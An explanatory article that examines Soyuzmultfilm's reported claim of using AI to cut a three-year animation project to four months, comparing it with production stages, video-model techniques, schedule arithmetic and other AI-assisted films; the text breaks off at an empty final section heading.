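# Soyuzmultfilm's use of AI to cut a three-year animation project to four months

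## What did Soyuzmultfilm announce in October 2026?

Soyuzmultfilm is a Moscow animation studio that made many of the best-known Soviet cartoons. Moscow 24 reported on 14 October 2026, in *«Союзмультфильм» сократил трехлетнюю работу до четырех месяцев благодаря ИИ* (2026), that the studio had used artificial intelligence (AI) to cut three years of work to four months. The project adapts books by the writer Yulia Ivanova for the screen. At first reading, the report most naturally means that the studio made a cartoon in four months that would otherwise have taken three years. The wording also allows weaker meanings, some of them much less remarkable.

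The Russian headline describes the cut as already made, using *сократил* ("cut" or "shortened"), a verb of completed action. The object of the verb is *трехлетнюю работу*, literally "three-year work", with no noun like "film" or "production" to specify the kind of work. The cut is attributed to AI with the phrase *благодаря ИИ*, "thanks to AI". The summary line under the headline uses the future tense for the adaptation, with the project described as something that *станет*, "will become", an adaptation of Ivanova's books.

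A good deal is missing from those two lines. Moscow 24 put no speaker's name in them and no occasion, such as a festival or a press conference. It is impossible to tell from them:

- which of Ivanova's books the studio is adapting
- whether the result is a film or a series, and how long it runs
- which AI tools the studio used, and for what
- how many people worked on it and what it cost
- when anyone will be able to watch it

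The word for the adaptation, *экранизация*, can mean a feature, a short or a series. In September, Moscow 24 had named the format in its headlines about two other Soyuzmultfilm projects. *«Союзмультфильм» представил мультсериал с детскими версиями известных героев* (2026) is about an animated series with child versions of the studio's famous characters. *«Союзмультфильм» сделает фильмы по «Вовке в Тридевятом царстве» и «Шайбу! Шайбу!»* (2026) is about two films that rework old studio cartoons.

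The author is also hard to identify. Yulia Ivanova is a common name in Russian, and the summary describes her only as a writer with more than one book. Without a title or publisher, matching the name to a particular person would be a guess. Her identity matters to the time claim because a few picture books and a series of novels would produce very different amounts of screen time. A title would also help in finding an earlier announcement of the adaptation, which might include a schedule.

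Soyuzmultfilm can be far more specific about a film, as it was with *Crazy Planet*, a plasticine feature due in 2027. *«Союзмультфильм» выпустит пластилиновый фильм «Безумная планета» в 2027 году*, from the Moscow city news agency (Агентство «Москва»), cites the studio's general producer, Yulia Osetinskaya, at the studio's licensing summit for its partners. It also gives the director (Sergei Merinov), the intended audience (families), the technique (plasticine combined with 3D) and the plot, in which two cosmonauts of the 31st century set out to explore planets that scientists have built for future humans. An outsider can hold the studio to these details, while the two lines about Ivanova's books offer much less to check.

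### The studio and the people who speak for it

Soyuzmultfilm opened on 10 June 1936. Elizaveta Zolotova writes in *«Союзмультфильм»* (2026) that the studio began by copying Walt Disney but soon developed its own style. Her list of its masterpieces includes *Hedgehog in the Fog*, *Well, Just You Wait!* (a series in which a wolf chases a hare), the *Karlson* films and *Cheburashka*, whose hero is a small, big-eared creature unknown to science.

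Soyuzmultfilm's reputation reached well beyond the Soviet Union. French audiences took to its films after the war, festivals at home and abroad gave them prizes, and in the 1950s the studios of Shanghai tried to create a Chinese equivalent, as Marion Poirson-Dechonne writes in *Soïouzmoultfilm*. The Communist Party had great influence in French film clubs at the time, but Poirson-Dechonne does not think this fully explains the French enthusiasm.

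Yuliana Slashcheva, who chairs the studio's board, says it then went through a long bad period, from 1985 to 2017. Vitalia Kashevarova reported her account in *В «Союзмультфильме» рассказали, что отличает их анимацию от зарубежной* on the studio's 90th birthday in June 2026. Slashcheva said the studio was not ready for the Soviet leadership's market reforms, and that output shrank and many of its masters left. She says Soyuzmultfilm now leads the Russian animation market again, but the article gives no figures for this and she is not a neutral judge. The studio owns a film company, SMF-Kino, which is making the two films from old cartoons that Moscow 24 reported in September. The state film-promotion body Roskino is also taking the studio's work abroad for the anniversary, starting in Serbia. aakr.ru's *Roskino and Soyuzmultfilm to Launch International Screenings of Russian Animation* lists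 recent titles such as *Warm Star* and *Two Trams* alongside Soviet classics like *Umka*.

Slashcheva also chairs the board of the Russian Animated Film Association, and www1.ru's *В России снимут свой «ответ Marvel и DC» от «Союзмультфильма»* (2024) describes her as head of the Gorky Film Studio. Boris Mashkovtsev, Soyuzmultfilm's general director, gave his views on AI in film-making in an interview that RT summarised thirteen days after the October announcement. RT's summary, *Глава «Союзмультфильма» Машковцев* (2026), does not mention the four-month project.

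At least three people regularly speak for the studio: Slashcheva, Mashkovtsev and Osetinskaya. It would help to know which of them, if any, made the October claim, because a general producer would normally know a film's schedule in detail, while a board chair is more likely to be talking about strategy. The studio has also contradicted itself on AI before, within a single day in April 2026, according to Alexander Sukhorukov in *«Союзмультфильм» ограничит применение ИИ производственной рутиной* (2026).

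### How an animated production normally runs

What "three-year work" might cover depends on what the work consists of. Studios differ in the details, but the usual order is this:

1. Script. Writers turn the story into scenes and dialogue. In an adaptation they also decide which parts of the books to drop.
2. Design. Artists settle how each character looks from every side and in every mood, and they paint the main backgrounds. Everyone who works on the film later has to match these drawings.
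3. Storyboard. Artists sketch the film shot by shot, showing what is in the frame and who moves where.
4. Animatic. An editor turns the storyboard into a rough timed video, usually with temporary voices, and the director uses it to fix the length and order of the shots. Throwing out a scene is cheap here, since nobody has animated it yet.
5. Modelling or drawing. For a 3D film, artists build each character as a digital model and fit it with a rig, a set of controls that works like a puppet's strings. For a plasticine film they sculpt puppets. In hand-drawn animation this step and the next largely merge.
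6. Animation. Animators make the characters move and act, one shot at a time.
7. Rendering. In 3D work, computers calculate the finished picture for every frame from the models, surfaces and lights.
8. Compositing. Artists combine characters, backgrounds and effects into one image.
9. Sound. The studio adds effects and music and mixes them with the voices. Actors often record their lines before the animation starts, so that the animators can match the mouths to the words.

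Everything up to the animatic is pre-production, the work before any final shot exists. Post-production includes compositing, sound, editing and final corrections.

An 80-minute film at the standard 24 frames a second has 115,200 frames. If a computer needed an hour to render each frame, one machine would take about 13 years, and a thousand machines would take under five days. Rendering time therefore depends largely on how many computers a studio can afford. The early stages of production can't be divided up this way, because they depend on each other and on a few people's decisions. An animator who starts before the director has approved the character may have to start again.

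A three-year project could be one feature or several seasons of short episodes. Unlike a feature, a series is made in overlapping episodes, so one can be in storyboard while the animators work on another, and later episodes reuse characters and backgrounds from the first. If the project were a series, the studio might finish the first episode long before the three years were up.

These stages have no standard duration because they depend on technique, length and team size, but a feature often takes several years. Slashcheva's plans for another project give a rough idea of the pace. In December 2024, according to www1.ru, she was preparing a science-fiction franchise with the novelist Sergei Lukyanenko. The writers were finalising the first two scripts, pre-production would take all of 2025, and production would begin in 2026 on a budget of 1 to 1.2 billion roubles per film. The comparison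 is loose because these are live-action films, which involve casting where a cartoon would have character design, but pre-production alone was to take three times as long as the four months in the October headline.

Even short films can take years when the technique is slow. Zhanna Tsybryaeva, who runs a plasticine animation studio and museum in Nizhny Novgorod, described a recent cartoon about the city's historical militia that needed more than two hundred background characters. Her team still sculpts the main characters by hand and uses AI to help with the crowd. In VSE42.RU's *Пластилин против нейросетей* (2026), she says that if they sculpted every figure, one short film would take years, "as it used to be".

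### What the studio may have meant

The boldest interpretation is that Soyuzmultfilm has a finished film or series that took four months from script to final mix. The headline supports this by using a verb for a completed action. The summary's future tense ("will become an adaptation") counts against it, though a journalist might well write that way about a finished but unreleased film. If the studio meant this, every stage from the script onwards had to fit into those four months, including the slow early ones where people wait for each other's decisions.

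Or the studio may have finished one stage, or one large task within a stage, in four months instead of three years. That would fit both tenses. It would also fit Lenta.ru's *Российские кинематографисты рассказали об использовании ИИ для ускорения производства* (2026), in which other Russian film-makers say they use AI for backgrounds, crowds, secondary characters and routine operations. Tsybryaeva's crowd shows how a real saving on one task can turn into a statement about years. But three years is a long time for one stage of one film. On this interpretation, either the project is very big or the three years refers to the whole production, in which case the headline compares the time for one part with the time for the whole.

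A third possibility is that the four months is a planned schedule. Studios often shorten schedules on paper, and a Russian journalist could properly use *сократил* for a plan cut from thirty-six months to four. This reading fits the future tense best. It would also make the announcement a forecast, with no measured result yet.

The summary's tense slightly suggests that the work is unfinished, in which case the four-month figure would describe a single stage or a schedule. This evidence is weak because it rests on one verb in a line that an editor may have written in a hurry. The dates on which the team started and finished the film, if it has finished, would settle the question.

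The claim also depends on the three-year baseline, meaning the time the same work would have taken without AI. The studio may have had a real three-year plan for Ivanova's books, with a budget and a team, before it brought in AI. It may have used its usual time for a project of this kind. Or somebody may have estimated afterwards how long the job would have taken by hand, as Tsybryaeva did with her crowd. "Three-year work" could mean any of these. A real plan would be the best evidence, because the studio would have made it before it had a saving to advertise, whereas an estimate made afterwards can easily be too high.

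It is also unclear whether the studio was counting calendar time or labour time. "Three-year work" most naturally means calendar time, the months between the start and the end of a production. But if the old plan had ten people and the new one had ninety, the production could go from three years to four months with no saving in labour time, the total time that everyone works. We would need to know the size of the team under both plans to credit AI with the difference.

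## How could AI cut three years of animation work to four months?

AI tools now exist for almost every stage of animated production, but they save the most time in the animation itself, where people spend months producing thousands of frames. Speeding up that stage isn't enough to cut a project from 36 months to 4. To do that through AI alone, a studio would have to make almost the whole schedule about ten times faster, including the script and approvals. AI probably sped up part of the work, and something else accounts for the rest of the reduction, such as a larger team or starting the four-month count after some of the work was done.

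### What the tools do at each stage

*Generative AI for Cel-Animation* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists the AI tools for each stage of producing drawn animation. The survey is nearly two years old, so it understates what current models can do, but the stages are the same.

A large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) can draft a script from a novel, so a studio adapting existing books could have a first draft within hours. But most of a script schedule usually goes on judging and rewriting the draft, and the books' author may want a say too.

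For design, image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion turn a line of text into concept images, which explore how a character or place might look. Tang and colleagues found that these programs could show the same character from several angles fairly faithfully, but often added irrelevant objects or nonsense lettering. A director can look at a hundred versions of a forest in a morning, but somebody still has to choose one and correct it. For storyboards, a language model splits the script into scene descriptions and an image model draws each one.

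Backgrounds suit AI well because they mostly don't move. The short film *The Dog & The Boy* had hand-drawn characters, but Netflix and its partners made its backgrounds with an image model trained on about 6,000 in-house backgrounds. Layout artists supplied line sketches, the model turned them into coloured pictures, and artists retouched the results by hand.

The next stage is the most tedious part of drawn animation. A lead animator draws the key poses, such as the crouch before a jump and the landing, and assistants draw the frames between them and colour everything in. *ToonComposer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that does both of the assistants' jobs in one step, using one coloured frame and as little as one sketch of a later pose. Earlier tools did the two jobs separately, so mistakes in the line drawings carried over into the colouring. The colouring tools also needed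 a sketch for every frame.

Li and colleagues asked 47 people to compare *ToonComposer*'s clips with those of three earlier research tools on 30 scenes. About 71% of the choices for best-looking clip went to *ToonComposer*, against 17% for the runner-up. This is good evidence that such tools are improving, but the study didn't measure how much time they would save an artist. The vote also didn't include hand-drawn animation. The examples Li and colleagues show are only 33 or 69 frames long, which is between one and three seconds of film.

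Other tools produce a whole shot from a still picture or a person's rough animation. They create the lighting, the texture and much of the movement, as well as filling in frames.

The film company Flawless sells a program that fits a 3D surface to an actor's face and animates the mouth from a recording of the new dialogue. An artist can then adjust the lips by hand. *Unearthing Notable Nuggets of the AI Gold Rush* (Hogg, 2026) describes this program and a tool from the company Batch that cuts people out of a shot frame by frame, a job known as rotoscoping. Both companies built their tools for live action, and their founders and staff supplied the descriptions. Hogg thinks AI in visual effects has reached the stage of inflated expectations. Simple cartoon mouths make lip movement easier to animate, but a cartoon face may have no realistic anatomy to track.

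Speech generators can read temporary dialogue for an animatic, so the director can time the shots before any actor comes in. They can also voice the finished film, though a studio may not want that. AI can generate music and sound effects too, but Tang and colleagues point out that matching them to the picture requires models that work from the video, because a text description contains no exact timing. When a model produces finished frames, clean-up (turning rough drawings into finished lines) largely disappears as a separate job, but someone has to correct the model's mistakes.

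AI was weakest at editing in January 2025, when Tang and colleagues found no AI method made specifically for cutting animation. Researchers have since moved towards models that make several connected shots with sound at once. *UnityShots* (2026) uses a memory that carries over from shot to shot, and *Découpage* (2026) is about giving a director control over picture and sound in long sequences of shots. If such systems work well in a studio, they could shorten editing and sound work as well as animation.

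### How a generative video model turns noise into a shot

A generative video model is an AI system that produces moving images from text, still images or rough footage. Most current ones use a method called diffusion, which works like this:

1. Compress the video. A minute of high-definition video contains about nine billion numbers, far too many to work on directly. One network, the encoder, shrinks the video to a much smaller set of numbers called latents. Another, the decoder, turns latents back into frames.
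2. Add noise to real clips. Engineers take the latents of a real clip and mix them with random numbers. At noise level t, which runs from 0 to 1, the mixture is (1 − t) × clip + t × noise.
3. Train a network to remove the noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and a caption. In the version Li and colleagues used, it has to predict clip − noise, which is the direction from the noise towards the clip. Training adjusts the network to make the squared error of this prediction as small as possible over a great many clips.
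4. Generate. For a new shot there is no clip, so the program starts at t = 1 with nothing but random numbers. The network predicts a direction, the program moves the latents a little way along it, and the two repeat this, often dozens of times. A picture emerges gradually.
5. Decode. The decoder turns the final latents into frames.

Step 1 needs a special kind of compression because ordinary formats such as JPEG save space in ways that can hide the structure a generative model needs, according to AI Engineer's (2026) notes on a talk by the researcher Sander Dieleman.

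Text can guide the process because every training clip came with a caption. The network has in effect learned which directions go with a caption like "a fox runs through snow", so a prompt moves each step towards pictures that match it. This makes good captions important. When OpenAI built its Sora video model, it first trained a separate captioning model to add detail to the descriptions of its training videos, as *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* explains.

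An image guides the process more tightly. The program compresses the image with the same encoder and attaches it to the noisy latents, so the network receives it at every step. *ToonComposer* treats the coloured first frame this way. It adds each sketch with a label for its place in time, so a pose meant for the fortieth frame affects that frame most. The artist can also adjust the strength of a sketch.

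A standard diffusion model generates all the frames of a clip together, which helps keep the movement smooth. But nobody can change the shot partway through, and MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* describes the process as slow. Researchers at MIT and Adobe used such a model to train a faster one, CausVid, which generates frames in order and can produce a clip in seconds. Computing time per attempt is therefore probably no longer the main obstacle to fast production. The number of attempts and the time people spend judging them matter more.

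### Why characters drift and directions go astray

Character consistency means keeping a character's face, proportions and clothes the same from shot to shot. A human animator does this by looking at the character sheet. A basic video model starts each shot from new random numbers, and a prompt like "a girl with a messy bun" fits millions of different girls. The girl will mostly look the same within one clip, but she may have a slightly rounder chin or a different collar in the next.

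A reference image helps because it narrows the millions of girls a model could draw to nearly one. But a single front view doesn't show the back of her head, so the model has to fill that in. Tang and colleagues found that models usually used character sheets as loose guides to style, so faces and colours changed from shot to shot.

The stronger remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, such as one film's character drawings. A common method keeps a layer's original weights W fixed and trains only a correction AB, where A and B are two thin tables of numbers, so that the layer uses W + AB. In a layer of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, if A has 24 columns and B has 24 rows, there are 240,000 numbers to train instead of 25 million. This makes it practical to train a separate correction for each character.

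Li and colleagues adapted Wan 2.1, a video model trained on natural footage, to make cartoons. The model produced good movement but did not capture how cartoons look. Ordinary fine-tuning changes movement and appearance together and can spoil the movement, so they designed a correction that works inside each frame separately and leaves the movement across frames alone. It scored 0.096 on one measure of visual error, a modest improvement on the ordinary method's 0.108.

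Fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem entirely. The makers of *Twins Hinahima*, a Japanese series from 2025, trained a correction for each character on more than 500 images, and Tang and colleagues still saw warped faces and drifting strands of hair. Fine-tuning also adds time to the schedule, because somebody has to design the character and produce the training images before it can start. If the director changes the character's nose afterwards, somebody has to redo some of that work.

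Exact direction is also hard, because text is a poor way to describe movement. "She hesitates, then opens the door" doesn't specify how long she hesitates or which shoulder moves first, and in comedy a few frames can decide whether a joke works. When Li and colleagues gave their model the prompt "an old man turns back" and a sketch of the final pose, it made him turn round directly. When they added a sketch for the middle of the shot and kept the same prompt, he picked up a piece of fruit first.

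Without such controls, the director's main option is another iteration, meaning another attempt at generating the shot. RightsTech's *How do AI models generate videos?* (2025) warns casual users that they will typically have to ask for "another pass or 10". A professional team has better tools but also higher standards. Tang and colleagues noted that artists often had to regenerate a whole sequence to change one joint angle or the edge of a shadow, which a traditional animator would just redraw.

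Animators can address much of this by giving the model rough animation as input. They make a crude version of the shot with the right timing, poses and framing, and the model keeps that movement while producing the finished look. The drawback is that a person still has to roughly animate the shot first.

### A worked case: "Dear Upstairs Neighbors"

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used this method to make a short film called "Dear Upstairs Neighbors". It is about Ada, a young woman kept awake by noise from the flat above, who imagines wilder and wilder explanations for it. Connie He, who had worked at Pixar, wrote and directed the film. The crew consisted of 45 artists and researchers, according to San Francisco SIGGRAPH, a local computer graphics society. Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’* describes several shots in detail.

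People did all the early work by hand. Connie He drew the storyboards. The production designer, Yingzong Xin, designed Ada and her bedroom and painted the concept art, using a calm, cool palette for the real world and neon colours for the hallucinations. Animators then made rough versions of the shots with ordinary software, some in 3D and some as 2D drawings. The film also had a human editor, Sarah Affleck, and composer, Yung Spielburg, according to Sundance Collab's *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*.

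The researchers fine-tuned two Google models, Veo for video and Imagen for still images, on Xin's artwork. The models then turned the rough animation into moving paintings. This step would have been extremely hard by traditional means because the brushwork changes with Ada's mood from moment to moment. Fine-tuning also solved a problem with her hair. By design, her messy bun must always show in her outline and never cover her face, which no solid 3D model can achieve from every angle. The fine-tuned Veo shifted the shapes smoothly as her head turned. Veo also upscaled the finished shots to 4K for the cinema.

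Several things did not work the first time:

- When the team tried text prompts alone, the fine-tuned model produced scenes that looked like Ada but moved in ways that Google calls "random, uncontrolled, and often bizarre".
- A howling dog, which Veo animated from one of Xin's paintings, came out too photorealistic, so the team made it again with a fine-tuned model.
- In another shot the outline of Ada's hair was too thin. A researcher marked the spot with a rough mask and had Veo add a tuft there, which avoided generating the whole shot again.

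The team reviewed its shots every day and revised them over several rounds, and no final shot was made in a single step. Google benefits when its models look easy to use, so its account of the difficulties is more believable than a claim of easy success would have been.

The film doesn't show that AI saves time. Its director said in No Film School's *Exploring the Hybrid AI and Animation Workflow Behind This Standout Short* that "the goal was never to save time" and that the team wanted to explore what the technology made possible. It would be unfair to call the production slow, though, because its style was unusual and the researchers had to invent some of their tools. A studio with a plain style and ready-made tools should be quicker.

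Script, storyboard, design, rough animation, editing and daily review still took people's time on the film. The models mainly replaced the finishing of the images: surfaces, lighting, paint and clean-up. Using them also created new work. In several of the shots that Google describes, an animator made the movement and a researcher ran the models that finished it, so any count of labour time would have to include those researchers.

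### The arithmetic of a ninefold cut

Suppose the stages of a production follow one another, and AI makes a share p of the schedule s times faster while the rest stays as it was. The remaining time, as a fraction of the original, is then:

(1 − p) + p/s

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when you speed up one of its parts. The first term is the time spent on work that AI doesn't affect. The project can't take less time than that, no matter how fast everything else becomes.

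Four months is one ninth of 36, or about 11%. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the rest could take no more than 11% of the original schedule, so AI's share, p, would have to be at least 89%. If AI does its share 20 times faster, p has to be about 94%. At 10 times faster, p has to be about 99%, which leaves under two weeks of the original three years for everything AI doesn't speed up. At less than 9 times, the project would take more than four months even if AI sped up all of the work.

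A hypothetical three-year project spends 6 months on the script, 6 on design and storyboards, 18 on animation and 6 on post-production. These figures are invented for illustration and don't come from Soyuzmultfilm.

| What gets faster | Script | Design and storyboard | Animation | Post-production | Total months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 36 |
| Animation, 10 times | 6 | 6 | 1.8 | 6 | 19.8 |
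| Animation takes no time at all | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Everything except the script, 10 times | 6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 9 |
| Every stage, 9 times | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.67 | 4 |

With this split, making animation ten times faster would cut the schedule by less than half. Making everything except the script ten times faster would still leave nine months. A different split would change these figures, but if animation took 30 of the 36 months, making it ten times faster would also leave nine months, more than twice the reported four.

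The value of s is also easy to overestimate, because it has to cover all the work of getting an accepted shot, not just the model's computing time. In another invented example, an animator needs ten days to finish a shot by hand. With AI, she spends two days on rough animation, the model runs for half a day over several iterations, and she and the director spend a day and a half on review and corrections. The total is four days, so s is only 2.5. Even if the model ran instantly, s would be below 3. With s at 2.5, the 18 months of animation in the table fall to 7.2, and the whole production takes just over 25 months.

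A studio can get a much higher s by skipping the rough animation and accepting any good-enough shot the model generates from a prompt and a reference image. That may suit a simple cartoon in which characters mostly stand and talk, but the director has less control over the acting, and the team will probably reject more shots.

### What else could produce the figure

The formula assumes that the stages run one after another, but much of the work in a real production can overlap. Composers can write music while animators are still working, and compositors can start on the first finished shots. If the studio in the invented schedule did most of its post-production during the animation, so that only one month remained after the last shot, it would save five months without any AI. Overlap would help most if the project is a series.

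Approvals take up calendar time even when hardly anyone is working. A production with twelve approvals that waits two weeks for each one spends about five and a half months waiting. A studio that trusts its director, or is in a hurry to show results, can drop half of these approvals. AI may help indirectly, because people can approve something that looks like the finished film faster than they can approve a sketch. But it can also slow approvals if people keep asking for another version because new ones are quick to make.

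Production time depends heavily on the length of the work. An 80-minute feature made in 36 months comes to about 2.2 finished minutes a month. At the same pace, a film of just under nine minutes takes four months without AI. In practice the film would have to be a little shorter, because script and design work don't shrink in proportion to running time. Simpler animation also takes less time. Many cartoons hold each drawing for two frames, which halves the number of drawings, and a character who only moves her mouth needs fewer still. If the old plan was for a richly animated feature and the new one is for a simply animated short, most of the saving comes from the change of plan.

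A larger team can save as much time as faster tools when the work is easy to divide. Hiring ten times as many animators has the same effect in the formula as making each one ten times faster, so the invented schedule again comes out at 19.8 months. In practice the larger team would be slightly slower, since new people need training and supervision. A script is harder to divide, so ten times as many writers would not finish it in a tenth of the time.

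The baseline matters just as much. If the studio could have made this cartoon in 18 months by its usual methods, finishing in four months would make production only 4.5 times faster. With AI that works ten times faster, p would then have to be about 86% instead of 99%. That is still a high share, but a production with a finished script and a simple style might reach it.

The starting point of the four-month count may matter most. Ivanova's books already exist, so the studio had a story, and it may also have had a script and character designs. Suppose it compared a full three-year schedule with only the time from the finished animatic to the final mix. In the invented schedule, the two stages in that period, animation and post-production, take 24 months by traditional means. If all but one month of post-production overlaps with animation, animation gets three of the four months. AI would then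 need to make animation six times faster, rather than the whole production nine times faster. With twice as many animators, three times faster would be enough.

The two lines from Moscow 24 give too little detail to rule out any of these explanations. The phrase "thanks to AI" suggests that AI played some part in the saving, but a writer could naturally use it whether AI accounted for a third of the saving or nearly all of it.

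In April, Sukhorukov reported, Soyuzmultfilm said it would limit AI to routine production work. Few film-makers would call the script, the character design and the director's decisions routine, and together they take up far more than 1% of any normal schedule. If the studio used AI only for routine work, AI alone did not take this project from a blank page to a finished film in four months.

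## What time and cost savings do other AI-made productions report?

Film-makers report large savings from AI, but the savings tend to be smaller when the figures cover more of a production. Netflix said it had made one effects sequence ten times faster, and 17 minutes of documentary footage twice as fast. The producers of "Critterz", a whole feature, aimed for a fourfold cut but are now heading for roughly a twofold one. "Hell Grind", a 2026 feature that reportedly took two weeks, is the big exception. If that is right, a ninefold cut, from three years to four months, is possible, at least for a film in which AI makes nearly everything on screen.

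### "Critterz"

"Critterz" is the closest match to the Soyuzmultfilm claim. It is a feature-length cartoon about woodland creatures that OpenAI backed to show what its tools could do. In September 2025 the producers planned to make it in nine months for under $30 million. AFP's *OpenAI backs AI-animated film for Cannes debut* (2025) compared this with three years and $100 million to $200 million for a typical major animated feature. Artists would draw sketches to feed into OpenAI's models, actors would voice the characters, and about 30 contributors would share the profits. The producers hoped to premiere it at the Cannes Film Festival in May 2026.

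The target of nine months instead of three years is a fourfold cut, less than half the ninefold cut Soyuzmultfilm reported. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) described the target as covering pre-production, production and post-production, but the team had a head start. Chad Nelson of OpenAI had begun developing the idea three years earlier and had already directed a short film with the same title. The feature also had a script, which two of the writers of *Paddington in Peru* were polishing.

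The size of the saving depends heavily on the film chosen for comparison. DLA Piper used *Toy Story 4*, which it said took about five years and cost an estimated $400 million. That is nearly seven times as long as the nine months for "Critterz" and more than 13 times its budget. But $400 million is twice the figure that Creative Bloq's *Will OpenAI's Critterz make or break AI filmmaking?* gives for an expensive Pixar film. AFP's three years is a general figure for big-studio features, not a schedule for making "Critterz" without AI.

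The film missed its nine-month schedule and Cannes after OpenAI shut down Sora, the video model the team was using, in spring 2026. In the Masters of Scale interview *OpenAI's Critterz blowback*, director Nik Kleverov said he learned about the shutdown around the same time as everyone else. According to Kleverov, OpenAI let the team keep its access, so they could have finished the film with Sora, but they didn't want to depend on a program that would lose its support within months. They tested other models and began rebuilding. At the Cannes film market they showed pieces of the film, some made with Sora and some remade.

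The loss of Sora explains part of the delay, but the team may already have been behind. Kleverov said the tool became unavailable in the middle of production, and by then the planned premiere was only about two months away.

For the original short, AI generated the characters and their world, and the film-makers animated them with ordinary software. For the feature, artists draw every character and setting by hand before the film-makers use video models. Creamer reported in the trade magazine Televisual that the producers have built their own production system, Woven, through a new AI company called amersia. Screen Daily quotes a description of the film as "human-led and AI-assisted".

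In May the producers were planning to release the film in the first quarter of 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026). That would be 16 to 19 months after the announcement, or about half of the three-year baseline. The comparison is rough because production could be shorter, since films often wait months between completion and release, or longer, if work began before September 2025. Nearly 15 months after the announcement, the film has not been released.

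Short productions run much less risk of losing a tool partway through. Kleverov said his company's AI projects for advertisers usually take two or three months, so the team can pick a set of programs and ignore updates until the job is done. A four-month cartoon would have a similarly low risk. On a long AI production, one delay can cause another, because the longer the work takes, the more likely the team is to have to change tools and redo finished shots.

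### Netflix's effects work

Netflix has given figures for parts of productions. Its effects artists used AI to make a scene of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires for the Argentine science-fiction series "El Eternauta". Entrepreneur's *Netflix Co-CEO Says the Company Used AI on a TV Show* describes this as a first for Netflix. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, told investors in July 2025 that the team had completed the sequence ten times faster than it could have with ordinary effects tools, according to TVBEurope.

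A collapsing building suits AI well. Artists usually model the building, simulate how it breaks up and where the dust goes, and then light and render the result. Viewers don't know exactly how the building should fall, so any convincing collapse will do. A cartoon heroine is harder because viewers have just seen her face in the previous shot and can notice if it changes.

The tenfold figure is also a poor guide to the schedule of the six-episode series. Suppose the sequence would have taken ten weeks of a two-year production and the artists finished it in one week. The production would save nine weeks out of 104, or under 9%, if all other work had to wait for the sequence, and no time if none did.

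A year later, Sarandos said the makers of a Netflix documentary had produced its 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage "twice as fast and at half the cost", according to Fortune (2026). The reported speed-up fell from tenfold to twofold, even though AI video improved a great deal between the two statements. But the jobs were different. A company can pick out the one shot where AI helped most, while 17 minutes of footage will usually include some shots where it helped less.

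Sarandos had good reason to mention savings. He was speaking about Netflix's financial results on both occasions, and in 2026 the company planned to spend up to $20 billion on content while its growth slowed. He could also choose from many productions, because Netflix's partners had used generative AI on 300 titles that year, mostly in post-production. Without figures for the others, it is hard to know whether twice as fast is typical or unusually good. I would guess it is at the better end.

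On some of those titles AI saved no time, because the makers would otherwise have scaled back or dropped the shots. According to Fortune, they used it for crowds, opening views of imaginary worlds and historical battles. The benefit was in what appears on screen, much as it was in "Dear Upstairs Neighbors", whose director never set out to save time. These cases have no fair baseline for measuring savings, since nobody would have done the same work by hand.

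### Features made almost entirely with AI

"Hell Grind" is by far the fastest feature here. A team of 15 made the 95-minute action fantasy in 14 days on the AI video platform Higgsfield, according to *Movies for Pennies* by the Ukrainian news site Komersant. Most of the team were prompt engineers, who specialise in writing instructions for AI models. The film cost under $500,000, of which $400,000 paid for computing. Komersant estimates that a Hollywood film on a similar visual scale would cost at least $50 million.

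Komersant compares costs, not production times. If the two weeks cover the whole production, the time was cut by much more than a factor of nine. A ninefold cut would mean the film would otherwise have taken 126 days, or just over four months, and hardly anyone could make a 95-minute effects-heavy film that quickly by traditional means.

The pace is demanding but possible. If an average shot lasts five seconds, the film has 1,140 shots, and each of the 15 people had to finish between five and six of them a day. That leaves little time for writing or for shots that go wrong. After computing, less than $100,000 remained for 15 people's pay, the script, the voices and the music. The team therefore most likely had a script and a plan before the 14 days began. The figures probably came from the makers or from Higgsfield, which sells the platform and benefits from impressive figures.

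"Gods Don't Give Gifts" took far longer. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) reports that generative AI made every image in this science-fiction feature, but that the voices and music are human. Its director, Zack London, said about 31 people worked 60-hour weeks on it for a year. It opened in a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December 2026, with a wide release due on 22 January 2027, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026).

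The two films took very different amounts of labour. Fifteen people working for 14 days come to about 7 person-months. If all 31 people on London's film worked the full year, they put in 372 person-months, not counting the extra hours in their long weeks. Both teams relied on AI for their pictures, so the tools alone can't explain a gap of more than fiftyfold. Much of it must come from how much a director rejects and how much of the preparation is counted.

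London's film also had an advantage over most children's cartoons. *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* (Cheng, 2026) describes it as an anthology, and a character who appears in one short story needs to look the same for only a few minutes, whereas a hero followed through a whole book adaptation must look the same from beginning to end. London did not estimate how many months the film would have taken without AI. He said AI let the team do things that would be "prohibitively expensive to do any other way", so a hand-made version was probably never an option.

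Some of the most striking figures for AI-made productions cover only one part of the work. The Korean studio CJ ENM made the horror film "Apartment" by filming live actors in front of a green screen and using Google's models for nearly everything else in the picture. *Four days, a green screen, and AI* (Chaban, 2026) describes the production for Google's cloud business, which sells those models. The four days were the time spent filming the actors, but someone who read only the headline could easily take them for the length of the whole production.

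Reported costs can be misleading in the same way. AFP mentions "DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict", an AI-animated feature from 2024 with a budget of $405. That wouldn't cover normal wages, so the figure presumably leaves out the makers' own time.

Arcana Labs, an American AI studio, plans to use AI more narrowly in its family cartoon "The Furry Wild West". Artists will write the script and draw the characters, settings and storyboards, and AI will add the movement between still pictures, according to Cheng (2026), in *AI Studio Arcana Labs to Produce Family Animated Feature*. An established animation studio might work more like this. But by the speed-up formula, such a film could be made nine times faster only if animation took up at least 89% of its original schedule.

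### The Russian productions

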